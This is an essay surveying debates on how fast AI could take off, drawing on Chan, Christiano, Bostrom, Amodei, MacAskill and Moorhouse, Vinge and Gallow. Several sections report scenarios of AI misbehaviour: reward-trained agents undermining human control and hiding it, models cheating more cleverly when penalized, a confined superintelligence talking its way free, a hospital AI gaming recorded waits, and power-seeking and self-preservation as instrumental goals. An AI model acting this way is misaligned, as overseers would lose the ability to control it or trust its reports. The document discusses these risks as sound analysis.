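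AI could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, solved a safety research problem better than human experts had. Such research by AI should help most where people can easily check the answer. It helps less for judging whether the AI systems doing the research are trustworthy, because much of the evidence would come from those systems.

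In *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a Breakthrough Journal article, two long-standing sceptics of predictions of environmental catastrophe see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, though they claim no special knowledge of AI. They note that others have traced recent incidents to poor programming and careless security. If that is all that went wrong, ordinary engineering can fix it. But people would still need time to find and fix the faults, so the argument about speed does not depend on AI having a will of its own.

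### When a few months' lead becomes decisive

Courts, elections and rival armies can restrain the powerful only while nobody can far outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion could end this balance even if nobody starts far ahead.

By one estimate, openly released models trail the best private ones by four months. At today's pace, a rival four months behind has a somewhat worse model. If progress were ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

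A lead in AI would not automatically give a country power, because a country with a brilliant drone design still has to build the drones. The lead would matter soonest in areas that rely entirely on software, and Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as their example of where a modest military advantage could become decisive. They also describe dangers within a country. A few people with secret access to the best models could use them to persuade key officials. Later, if AI ran the main functions of the state, a leader would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power.

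Even the prospect of a decisive lead could cause a war. A government that expects its rival to become unbeatable within months has a reason to threaten or attack now, and it may do so even if it is mistaken. In a ten-year takeoff, it would have time to find out what the rival really had and to negotiate.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities may spread quickly enough to preserve the balance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that capabilities spreading through theft would be a further danger. If a company built a very powerful model and held it back for safety reasons, Christiano thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal or leak the model or the methods behind it. The company would then be racing against someone who hadn't promised to wait. A leak could prevent one company from dominating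 everybody else, but it would also make it harder for anyone to stop.

### Attacks that spread by themselves

Faster AI doesn't necessarily favour attackers. Chan and colleagues think attacks and defences could speed up together in cybersecurity, where both sides work mainly in software. An AI that can find a flaw in a program can often help repair it. But a hospital may still be slower than an attacker, because it has to install the repair and may first have to test it on equipment that patients depend on.

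The imbalance is larger in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

AI can speed up both attackers and defenders and still leave the defenders worse off. Suppose it takes a year to design either a virus or a vaccine, and another year to make and distribute the vaccine. Attackers can then design two viruses in the time defenders need to respond to one. If AI cuts design time to a week, defenders need only about a year to respond, but attackers can design about fifty viruses in that year. The real ratio would be less extreme, because attackers would also need time and skill to make each virus in a laboratory.

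If models that can help make biological weapons arrive before safeguards against their misuse, people are exposed until the safeguards are ready. Developing those safeguards might take a year whether the takeoff is sudden or gradual, but in a sudden takeoff the models would become far more capable during that year.

The Breakthrough Journal essay is more persuasive here. It argues that new risks usually resemble old ones, and that the useful measures are less novel than either side supposes. Masks and air filters, for example, work against new viruses. A government that stockpiled them before an emergency would not need to match an attacker's speed.

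### Laws written for earlier systems

If AI progressed at ten times the current pace, a law that takes two years to pass would take effect after twenty years' worth of progress. Lawmakers who wrote an AI law in 2006 could hardly have planned for language models that write most of a company's code. The table shows the same calculation for quicker responses, using example durations and measuring progress in time at the current pace.

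| Response | Time it takes | Progress meanwhile, at twice the pace | At ten times the pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A company's safety review | 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 14 months |
| An emergency regulation | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| A law | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

Progress would take some time to become that fast. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles about nine times in the first 17 months after full automation. Nine doublings at today's rate would take about 40 months. A law that lawmakers started on the day of full automation and finished 17 months later would therefore be a little over three years behind, and might still be useful. If they started only at the end of those 17 months, they would face the much larger gaps in the last column. (The equation is no guide to what would happen next, since it reaches infinity less than two months later.)

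Governments could avoid much of this delay by passing laws in advance that take effect when certain evidence appears. To recognize that evidence, they would have to know what was happening inside the companies, which use their newest models before anyone else does. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't properly cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report. They suggest that companies report standard figures, such as how much of the research AI does and how fast algorithms are improving. They also suggest placing independent inspectors inside some companies, as the United States does at nuclear power stations.

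Some of their proposals would slow the takeoff itself. For example, a government could limit how fast capabilities may rise, or require companies to run the most powerful AI researchers on networks disconnected from the internet. But a government could also use such powers to slow every company except a favoured one. The rules would also need a trigger that people could agree on, and the dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its own acceleration threshold shows how hard that is.

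Chan and colleagues are not certain that even superhuman AI would transform technology quickly, since experiments, factories and regulators would still cause delays. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it became superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond. But these delays would protect people from some dangers more than others. Slow factories would hold back a robot army, but not a computer attack, a campaign of persuasion, or a laboratory's loss of control over its own systems.

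### Why Christiano now sees danger soon

Christiano was for years the best-known defender of the gradual view. In his 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he warned the audience that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end". In the Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person fighting the US military. In the transcript published by Christiano and Wiblin, he adds that many people would quite possibly die, and that even if they survived, humanity would no longer govern itself. He has been on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee since September, but he gave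 the lectures as an individual.

Christiano has changed his mind less than the contrast with 2023 suggests. Mowshowitz observes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016. Even while defending the gradual view, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He now says that the most obvious error in his past predictions was expecting slower progress.

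Christiano (2026), in *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, argues that AI could take over all AI research in several months to several years. If the resulting feedback is strong enough, six months could then bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes this would produce superintelligence. Companies train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. Penalizing cheating sometimes produces models that cheat more cleverly. If developers build superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects people to lose control of it permanently.

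The step from rewards to a bid for control is the most disputed, because it depends on whether advanced systems would tend to seek power. The earlier steps rest partly on recent measurements. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Christiano cited a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. AI completed fewer than 2 percent of them acceptably a year ago and now completes about 40 percent. Christiano put the chance of a sustained acceleration at 50 percent two months before the lectures and now puts it at about two-thirds, though he has little confidence in the data.

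Mathematics influenced him a great deal. He believes that AI brought more progress to the field in October than the previous decade had, and he asks what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. In BetaKit (2026), a report on the second lecture, he grants that machine learning is "messier" and needs more computing power, but points out that companies are investing much more in automating it. The difference may be larger than he allows, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof in seconds, while a machine learning researcher may have to train a large model to test an idea.

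Christiano's estimates differ in what they cover and in what they assume about precautions.

| Event | Condition | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control within one year | All things considered, September | 4% |
| Loss of control within three years | All things considered, September | 15% |
| AI takeover | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way, November | About 50% |
| AI takeover within three years | Realistic policy responses, November | "Exceptionally high", no figure |
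| Superintelligence within one year | Nobody slows down, November | About a third |
| Loss of control within one year | None stated, November | Closer to 10% than to 1% |
| Loss of control within one year | No precautions that significantly slow developers, November | Well above 10% |

Some of these figures are consistent with each other. If superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year, and a takeover follows in half of those cases, the chance of a takeover is about 17 percent, well above 10. The September figures are lower partly because they include the chance that companies or governments slow down, and they also predate METR's report on Anthropic. "Closer to 10 percent than to 1" need not mean a large rise from 4 percent, since 6 percent is also closer to 10 than to 1.

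Christiano says any number here is a subjective opinion, because there is no model or set of similar past events to calculate it from. Other people's numbers are hard to compare with his. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gives more than a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade. That is a worse event, over a longer period, than the one Christiano estimated.

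A Breakthrough Journal article objects that such figures look precise and empirical but depend on unexamined assumptions. Infobae also cites the technology site Gizmodo, which noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, but thought it cynical to consider only that. Christiano's September estimate of 4 percent a year is not a measurement. But even if it were ten times too high, 0.4 percent a year would still be a large chance of an irreversible outcome that affected everyone.

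Christiano wants companies to slow down now, before an emergency forces them to. Mowshowitz summarizes the proposal as a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are good enough to continue. Christiano also asks developers to share evidence about risks, agree on safety standards, and support coordination between countries. He does not expect that people could simply switch off a dangerous system later, because by then many would depend on it, those who gave it up would fear rivals who hadn't, and the AI itself might disrupt their attempts to agree.

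### A gradual takeoff can also end badly

The extra time in a gradual takeoff helps only if people can use it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humanity could lose control over the course of decades, without a sudden leap or an AI that plans a takeover. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, who also become less able to make them do so.

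A government that gets most of its revenue from income tax has a strong reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If AI companies pay nearly all the tax instead, the government loses little money when its citizens do badly, and a strike no longer threatens it. Citizens can still vote, but the companies that fund the state may have more influence over what it does. Each step in this change may be legal and profitable, and the change may never look like an emergency on any single day.

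David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the L.A. Times that people hand over more power to AI as it automates more of the economy and society. A ten-year takeoff would give them ten years to notice this. But if they lose bargaining power as AI takes over more work, they may be least able to act when the problem is clearest. A slower takeoff helps more with problems that people need time to solve than with problems that somebody profits from leaving unsolved. It would make safety research and vaccine production easier, but would not give a company a reason to keep human workers.

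### Whether slowing down would help

The economist Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that slowing AI would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion. If the explosion starts when AI reaches some threshold, slower progress would only delay it. Halving the pace might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Smith thinks only a complete halt could prevent the explosion, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He also doubts that alignment research could keep up once the explosion began, since superintelligent AI would do the research and decide on its own alignment.

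Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues instead in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two matters. How much it matters depends on how long the necessary safety work would take. If the work is equally likely to take any length of time from one to ten years, and the explosion is two years away, the chance of finishing in time is 11 percent. If slowing moves the explosion to four years away, as in Smith's first example, the chance triples to 33 percent. On these assumptions, the few extra years that Smith calls "small potatoes" would matter a lot.

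An early delay would help little if researchers can do the crucial work only on systems close to superintelligence. It would then be better to slow down near that threshold. Smith overlooks this possibility because he considers only the time before the explosion. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Such a limit would also apply during the explosion, if governments could enforce it.

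Smith also argues that steady progress may be as dangerous as an intelligence explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an explosion. He may well be right, but this gives people more reason to slow down. He accepts that slowing down might let alignment research catch up if progress is steady. Nobody knows which kind of progress is coming, but a delay could help a great deal in one case and somewhat in the other. It would also postpone the benefits of AI, including cures for people who are ill now.

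People also disagree about whether a slowdown is possible. In a 1993 passage that Smith quotes, Vernor Vinge argued that every advance in automation is so advantageous that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Smith is a little more hopeful and thinks enough fear could produce a slowdown, though not a halt. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have nevertheless proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* lists with the date 23 September 2026.

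Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks a slowdown would need the agreement of fewer than ten people, mainly the heads of AI labs and the leaders of a few countries. In an interview, he complains that the lab heads don't want to hear this because they will consider only steps that others take with them.

The list is short because training the best models is so expensive, but it may grow. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $12 million in four years, even without cheaper chips, and many more organisations could afford one. A limit on chips alone would therefore become less effective every year, but the pause in algorithmic progress that Christiano wants would help to keep the number of decision-makers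 small.

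## How a sudden takeoff could go well

The case for a sudden takeoff is that waiting does harm. If AI could cure most diseases and make energy and goods cheap within a few years, every year of delay would mean avoidable deaths and poverty. The strength of this case depends on how much faster research could go, how soon the results would reach people, and whether whoever controlled the AI would share them.

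### More research labour than the world has ever had

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that AI research labour could grow about 25-fold a year. The computing power available for running models rises about 2.5-fold each year, and each unit of it does about ten times more work than the year before. While AI does only a small share of research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI does about as much research as people do, the total starts to grow at nearly AI's rate.

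MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Their model allows for duplicated work and for ideas that get harder to find. Even in their conservative scenario, where the largest training runs have stopped growing and AI does not speed up its own improvement, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the projected growth still exceeds it a thousandfold.

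The margin is less comfortable than it looks, because extra thinking doesn't help with questions that only a slow experiment can answer. A century of progress is also an average over all fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that mathematics, computer science and simulation-based research could bring the average up to that level even if medicine made no progress. So someone can accept their forecast and still doubt that cures would come quickly.

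Making energy and materials cheap takes construction as well as research. People produce energy equal to about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They could produce a hundred times as much by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts, but they lack the labour to build that many solar panels. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could double every few years, or even every few months, if robots could do nearly all the work of making factories, power plants and more robots. At one doubling a year, output would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years.

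### Amodei's forecast for medicine

The best-known argument about medicine comes from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay about what AI could bring "if everything goes right". It describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei predicts that such AI would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

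In this forecast, AI does a biologist's whole job, including planning experiments for robots or people to carry out. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools, such as a new kind of microscope or a way to edit genes. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because a few people make most of them and many could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

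Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. People remember CRISPR because it worked and forget the bacterial oddities that looked just as promising but led nowhere, which AI would also have to test.

Making major discoveries at ten times the rate also might not speed up all of biology tenfold. If these discoveries account for half of the progress and the rest continues at its old pace, biology advances 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress takes about 18 years. Amodei avoids this problem by arguing that nearly everything else in the field follows from the major discoveries. His argument is more plausible for laboratory science than for testing drugs on patients.

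### What intelligence cannot hurry

Amodei rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world in days, and lists five things that would hold it back.

| Limit | Example | What AI might do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | Replace some animal experiments with laboratory tests |
| Missing data | Physicists have too little accelerator data to choose between theories | Help to build a bigger accelerator |
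| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead | Predict slightly further |
| People | Trial rules, habits and governments change slowly | Help to improve the trial system |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Some of these limits would loosen with time, so Amodei expects them to hold AI back most at the start. Suppose a drug prevents dementia, but the benefit takes ten years to appear. Nobody could prove within five years that it works, unless AI first found an early sign, perhaps in the blood, that reliably predicted the benefit. Finding and confirming that sign would take time too, but later trials of similar drugs could then be much shorter.

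### Which problems can wait for AI

A common view is that people need to solve only alignment, because an aligned superintelligence could solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand today may mostly be doing work that AI would soon do much faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which would probably arrive late in an intelligence explosion.

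AI could help with some of the political problems as well. Two governments might fail to reach a good agreement because each would have to reveal secrets to get it. They could instead give those secrets to AI negotiators that reported only the final deal and kept no record of the rest. AI could also check claims, forecast the effects of policies, and help verify that countries were keeping to a treaty.

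This help would come too late for some problems. If a politician used moderately capable AI to seize a country, that politician would probably control the superintelligence that came later, and nobody else could use it to restore the old government. New institutions and treaties can also take years to negotiate, even with excellent advice.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whoever gets there first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having all of them. Once one country had won, it would no longer have this reason to share.

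A sudden takeoff could therefore go well only if people had settled these questions beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its speed, with the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. They think people would make worse decisions with so little time, though they don't claim that rapid progress would be worse than ordinary progress.

### What a year of delay costs

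In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, because people who refuse to play are safe, while everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose a successful transition to superintelligence would end these deaths at once. If only lives count and the risk that AI kills everyone is 10 percent, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by more than about 0.68 percentage points, to below 9.32 percent. The threshold is slightly less than 0.75 points because some of the people who died during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk were already below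 0.7 percent, even eliminating it would not save enough lives to justify a year's delay.

The answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
| --- | --- |
| Success ends all deaths at once | 0.75 points |
| Cures add only 20 years to lives that have 40 left on average | 0.25 |
| A year's delay to AI makes the cures only three months later | 0.19 |
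| Only a fifth of people get the cures | 0.15 |
| A hundred future people count for each person alive today | 0.007 |

Delaying AI can do just as much harm when cures are slow to reach patients. If every cure takes eight years to reach patients once AI has arrived, delaying AI by a year still makes each cure a year later. The delay does less harm if something other than AI is holding the cures up. If hospitals and regulators need years to prepare, and use the extra year to do so, the cures might come only a few months later.

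Unequal access to treatments matters because everyone would bear the risk, including people who couldn't get them. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. This holds only if the treatments reach them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) hopes that AI could reduce global inequality, but thinks that sharing its benefits fairly will take deliberate effort.

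Counting future generations changes the answer most, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while they would lose comparatively little from a year's delay. A tiny cut in risk could therefore justify a long wait. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but his new paper deliberately considers only people who already exist. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the extraordinary moral weight some people give to human extinction is not a good reason to treat AI differently from other policy questions. A reader who gives future people even a small fraction of the weight of present people will still get a threshold much lower than 0.75.

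### How long Bostrom would wait

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, but could stay as healthy as 20-year-olds and live for about 1,400 more years with it. Launching would then raise average life expectancy unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

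The 97 percent figure is easy to misuse because it comes from treating 1,400 years of life as worth exactly 35 times as much as 40, though Bostrom acknowledges that few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the time they have left. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer.

He adds that option by assuming that safety work cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. This table from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* shows how long a wait would maximize life expectancy.

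| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting gains little if safety work is very slow, and a year or two is enough if it is very fast. The longest waits are recommended when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily. Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. With a 50 percent risk that falls by only 1 percent a year, the recommendation is to launch at once, but if people also value each future year 3 percent less than the one before it, the recommended wait becomes 29 years.

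The model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, so that the average person has 40 years left. The true rate is about 0.75 percent, because most people now alive are fairly young. If the risk from launching starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by 2 points. That roughly matches the 2.5 percent who die that year in Bostrom's model, but it is far more than the 0.75 percent who actually would. With 0.75 percent in his formula, the best wait rises from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but the corrected wait is still years. If the risk starts at 5 percent and falls at the same rate, launching at once is still best in the model.

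In a later version of the model, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest when researchers can study the finished system. In one example, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, then 25 percent a year for the next twelve, and more slowly after that. A 20 percent risk falls to about 14 percent after the first period and 10.5 percent after the second, when launching becomes the best choice in the model. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely.

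He prefers a late pause partly because an early one could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving while nobody trained large models, making progress more explosive when the pause ended. But a late pause works only if someone can still stop the AI's development. If AI were improving itself within weeks, the developer would have to halt it at the right moment and be sure it had stopped.

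*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* angered some readers who knew Bostrom for his warnings about extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent". A commenter objects that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. The simple version of the model is open to this objection, since it puts the value of a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years slightly above that of 40 certain years. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people, but that doing so might be one part of a more plausible view.

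### A shorter rivalry and a careful leader

A sudden takeoff might also shorten a dangerous period. Bostrom notes that AI just below the human level could help people make biological weapons or could provoke a war, and that more advanced AI might protect against such dangers. If the risk of a catastrophic war is 1 percent a year while rivals compete, shortening the competition from ten years to one would cut the total risk from almost 10 percent to 1 percent.

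This argument works only if a faster takeoff leaves the yearly risk about the same. If squeezing the competition into one year raised that year's risk to 10 percent, there would be no benefit. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very rapid technological progress to significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years. The argument also assumes the rivalry ends in a settlement the losers can accept. If it ends because one side can dominate the others, war may be less likely, but the result may be very bad for most people.

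A company that is a year ahead of its rivals could pause for up to a year to test its system for safety and still be first. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends on its own when a rival catches up. He estimates that current leads are only a few months. In his example, that would be enough time for the first burst of safety work but not for the full 1.3 years.

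A faster takeoff does not lengthen this pause, because a rival four months behind still reaches the same point four months later. It does widen the gap in ability during those months, but that would help a reckless leader as much as a careful one. The leader may not be careful, because competition can reward whoever spends the least time on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the leader could promise in advance to share power and benefits, since 80 percent of an enormous gain would be plenty, but rivals would need some reason to believe the promise.

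### Whether the benefits need a sudden takeoff

Amodei's medical forecast requires very capable AI, but not a takeoff that lasts only months. The 5 to 10 years he forecasts begin when AI surpasses the best human researchers, and most of the speed comes from running millions of copies. He expects AI will probably help build better AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because extra intelligence brings diminishing gains. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's essay, objects that he gives no reason why AI would stay near the level of the best humans for so long.

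Suppose AI reaches Amodei's threshold in the same year in two worlds, but superintelligence follows one year later in the first and ten years later in the second. Both worlds have millions of excellent AI biologists from the start, and if Amodei is right, both make decades of medical progress in those ten years. The first world's only advantage is what superintelligence can add, which in medicine is limited by how fast cells grow, patients respond and trials finish. The advantage might be larger in mathematics or software.

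Preventable deaths are therefore a better reason to start early than to have a short takeoff. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting earlier could even make the takeoff more gradual. If researchers improve AI algorithms now, AI will have fewer easy improvements left to make all at once later. People would get useful AI sooner and have longer to adapt before the fastest changes.

An early start also leaves less time to prepare for the first dangerous systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei uses the same definition of powerful AI for the systems that worry him as for those that would bring the benefits. A gradual takeoff from that level would give people time to correct some mistakes, but the first such systems would still need to be aligned well enough to trust with the research.

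## Whether the effects would be strange rather than good or bad

To calculate how long to wait for superintelligence, Bostrom had to assume that it would bring either 1,400 years of healthy life or the death of everyone. On a third view of takeoff, much better AI would be neither kind nor hostile by default, and people today cannot foresee its effects. The best-known statement of this view is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA.

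### Vinge's wall across the future

Vinge expected minds greater than human ones to appear between 2005 and 2030. They might come from AI, computer networks, links between people and machines, or changes to the human brain. He argued that people can test ideas in their heads, often thousands of times faster than natural selection can test new designs by letting animals live or die with them. Minds that ran such tests much faster still would make the future as different from the human past as people are from other animals. Vinge called their arrival a singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded".

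Vernor Vinge's evidence came partly from his own trade, science fiction. Its writers had once placed the unimaginable millions of years ahead. By 1993, he wrote, their most careful extrapolations put it quite soon, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". This is a stronger claim than saying that forecasters make mistakes. Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but they could still describe what they were forecasting.

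Vinge distinguished a weakly superhuman mind, which is human-like but runs faster, from a strongly superhuman mind, which also thinks in better ways. He did not think speed alone would create the wall. A dog would probably gain no human insight from a thousand years of thinking like a dog. Vinge's distinction helps explain why Amodei can forecast medical progress. Much of Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of more researchers working faster, so he can reason from what human researchers do, but nobody has a similar starting point for strongly superhuman minds.

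Yet Vinge himself believed that people could foresee some outcomes of superhuman AI without knowing how they would come about. He thought people could not keep such an AI confined, and asked the reader to imagine being locked up by jailers who think a million times more slowly. One day for the jailers would give the prisoner about 2,700 years to think. Vinge did not know what advice the prisoner would offer them, but he had little doubt that some of it would lead to freedom. He also named human extinction as one possible result.

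He also claimed that the new era would be "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". In his view, that frame assumes separate minds that stay much the same and share little with one another. Strongly superhuman minds might copy parts of themselves, merge and divide. If two people merged for a year and then divided into three, better forecasting would not settle which of the three had to keep a promise that one of the original two had made.

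This claim applies to less of the future than Vinge suggests. He also considered people who chose to stay as they were, and hoped they would receive "benign treatment". We could still use ordinary ideas of good and bad to judge what happened to them, such as whether they had enough to eat or were still alive.

### Moves, aims and reactions

When people call AI unpredictable, they may mean that nobody knows what it will do next, what it is trying to achieve, or how society will react. Suppose a hospital uses an AI to shorten its waiting times. The staff may not be able to predict what timetable it will produce. They may also not know whether it aims to shorten the actual waits or only the recorded ones, which it could do by registering patients late. Even if the timetable is good and the AI has the right aim, nurses might refuse to work the new shifts, or patients from the next city might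 hear about the short waits and fill the hospital again.

Uncertainty about an AI's individual actions matters least, because the outcome can be predictable even when the actions are not. *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) illustrates this with the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky could not predict Kasparov's next move. His best guess was the move that looked strongest to him, and he would have guessed the same for a weaker grandmaster. But he could predict that Kasparov would probably win. Similarly, a passenger being driven to the airport in an unfamiliar city can't say where the friend at the wheel will turn, but can confidently expect to arrive.

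A commenter under the essay says this isn't mysterious, because a thermostat works the same way. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is easier to predict than the actions because the thermostat keeps adjusting its actions to get that result.

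All these predictions depend on knowing the aim. The passenger has to know that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the city. The more capable someone is, the more their aim helps to predict the result. Beginners who want to win at chess often lose, but a spectator who knows that Kasparov wants to win can be almost certain that he will. A superintelligence might therefore be easier to predict than a weaker system in one respect, because anyone who knew its aim would know roughly where things would end up. That would no longer hold if it faced an equal with a different aim, just as nobody could confidently predict the winner if Kasparov played someone as good as himself.

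Even if Kasparov is certain to win a chess game, he might sacrifice his queen to do it, so someone who cared only about the queen would learn little from knowing who would win. Similarly, if a superintelligence pursued an aim that had nothing to do with people, we might learn little about what would happen to them from knowing that it would succeed.

### What unknown aims might have in common

Even if an AI's aim is unknown, something about the outcome may be predictable. The main argument for this is that very different aims call for similar means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in a 2012 paper and later in *Superintelligence*. Gallow (2024) sets out their reasoning in *Instrumental Divergence* and then criticizes it.

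Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that an agent of any intelligence could have any goal. A superintelligence's only goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. It would calculate more of them if it kept running, kept the same goal and had more computers. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence, and he lists five widely useful means: survival, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, better technology and more resources. People could threaten the calculation, and their bodies contain materials that the AI could use. He therefore thinks that the default outcome of building a superintelligence is "existential catastrophe". If he is right, the result would be predictably terrible even if nobody could predict the AI's goals.

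A related argument, the fragility of value, does not assume that the AI seeks power. In the 2009 essay *Value Is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts, and that a future missing just one of them might be worth almost nothing. One of his examples is boredom: an AI that shared every human value except the wish for variety might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

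Suppose a good future requires an AI to get ten such things right. If it has a 50 percent chance with each, it gets all ten right about once in a thousand tries. If training raises that chance to 99 percent, it gets all ten right about 90 percent of the time. So the argument is strong if the AI's aims are picked at random, but much weaker if developers have shaped them with some success. The argument also assumes that one missing value ruins everything else. Some omissions might do that, but others would only make the world duller than it could have been.

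### Gallow's test of random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's argument by granting, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence he calls Sia has desires and that these are in effect picked by chance. In his model, a desire function assigns a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for worlds that satisfy Sia more. Before anyone knows Sia's desires, every world has the same expected score, scores above and below the average are equally likely, and knowing one world's score doesn't help predict another's. Gallow then asks which choices such desires would favour.

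Sia's desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options. If Sia can seize a power station or leave it alone, just as many possible desires favour seizing it as favour leaving it. Bostrom's pi example turns out differently because the AI in it wants as much as possible of something. An AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would lose time by gathering resources first.

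Gallow also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his goals, but he does not try to become one because he values his time more. So even if power would be useful to Sia, it does not follow that Sia would seek it.

Three biases do remain when Sia has more options or decides in stages.

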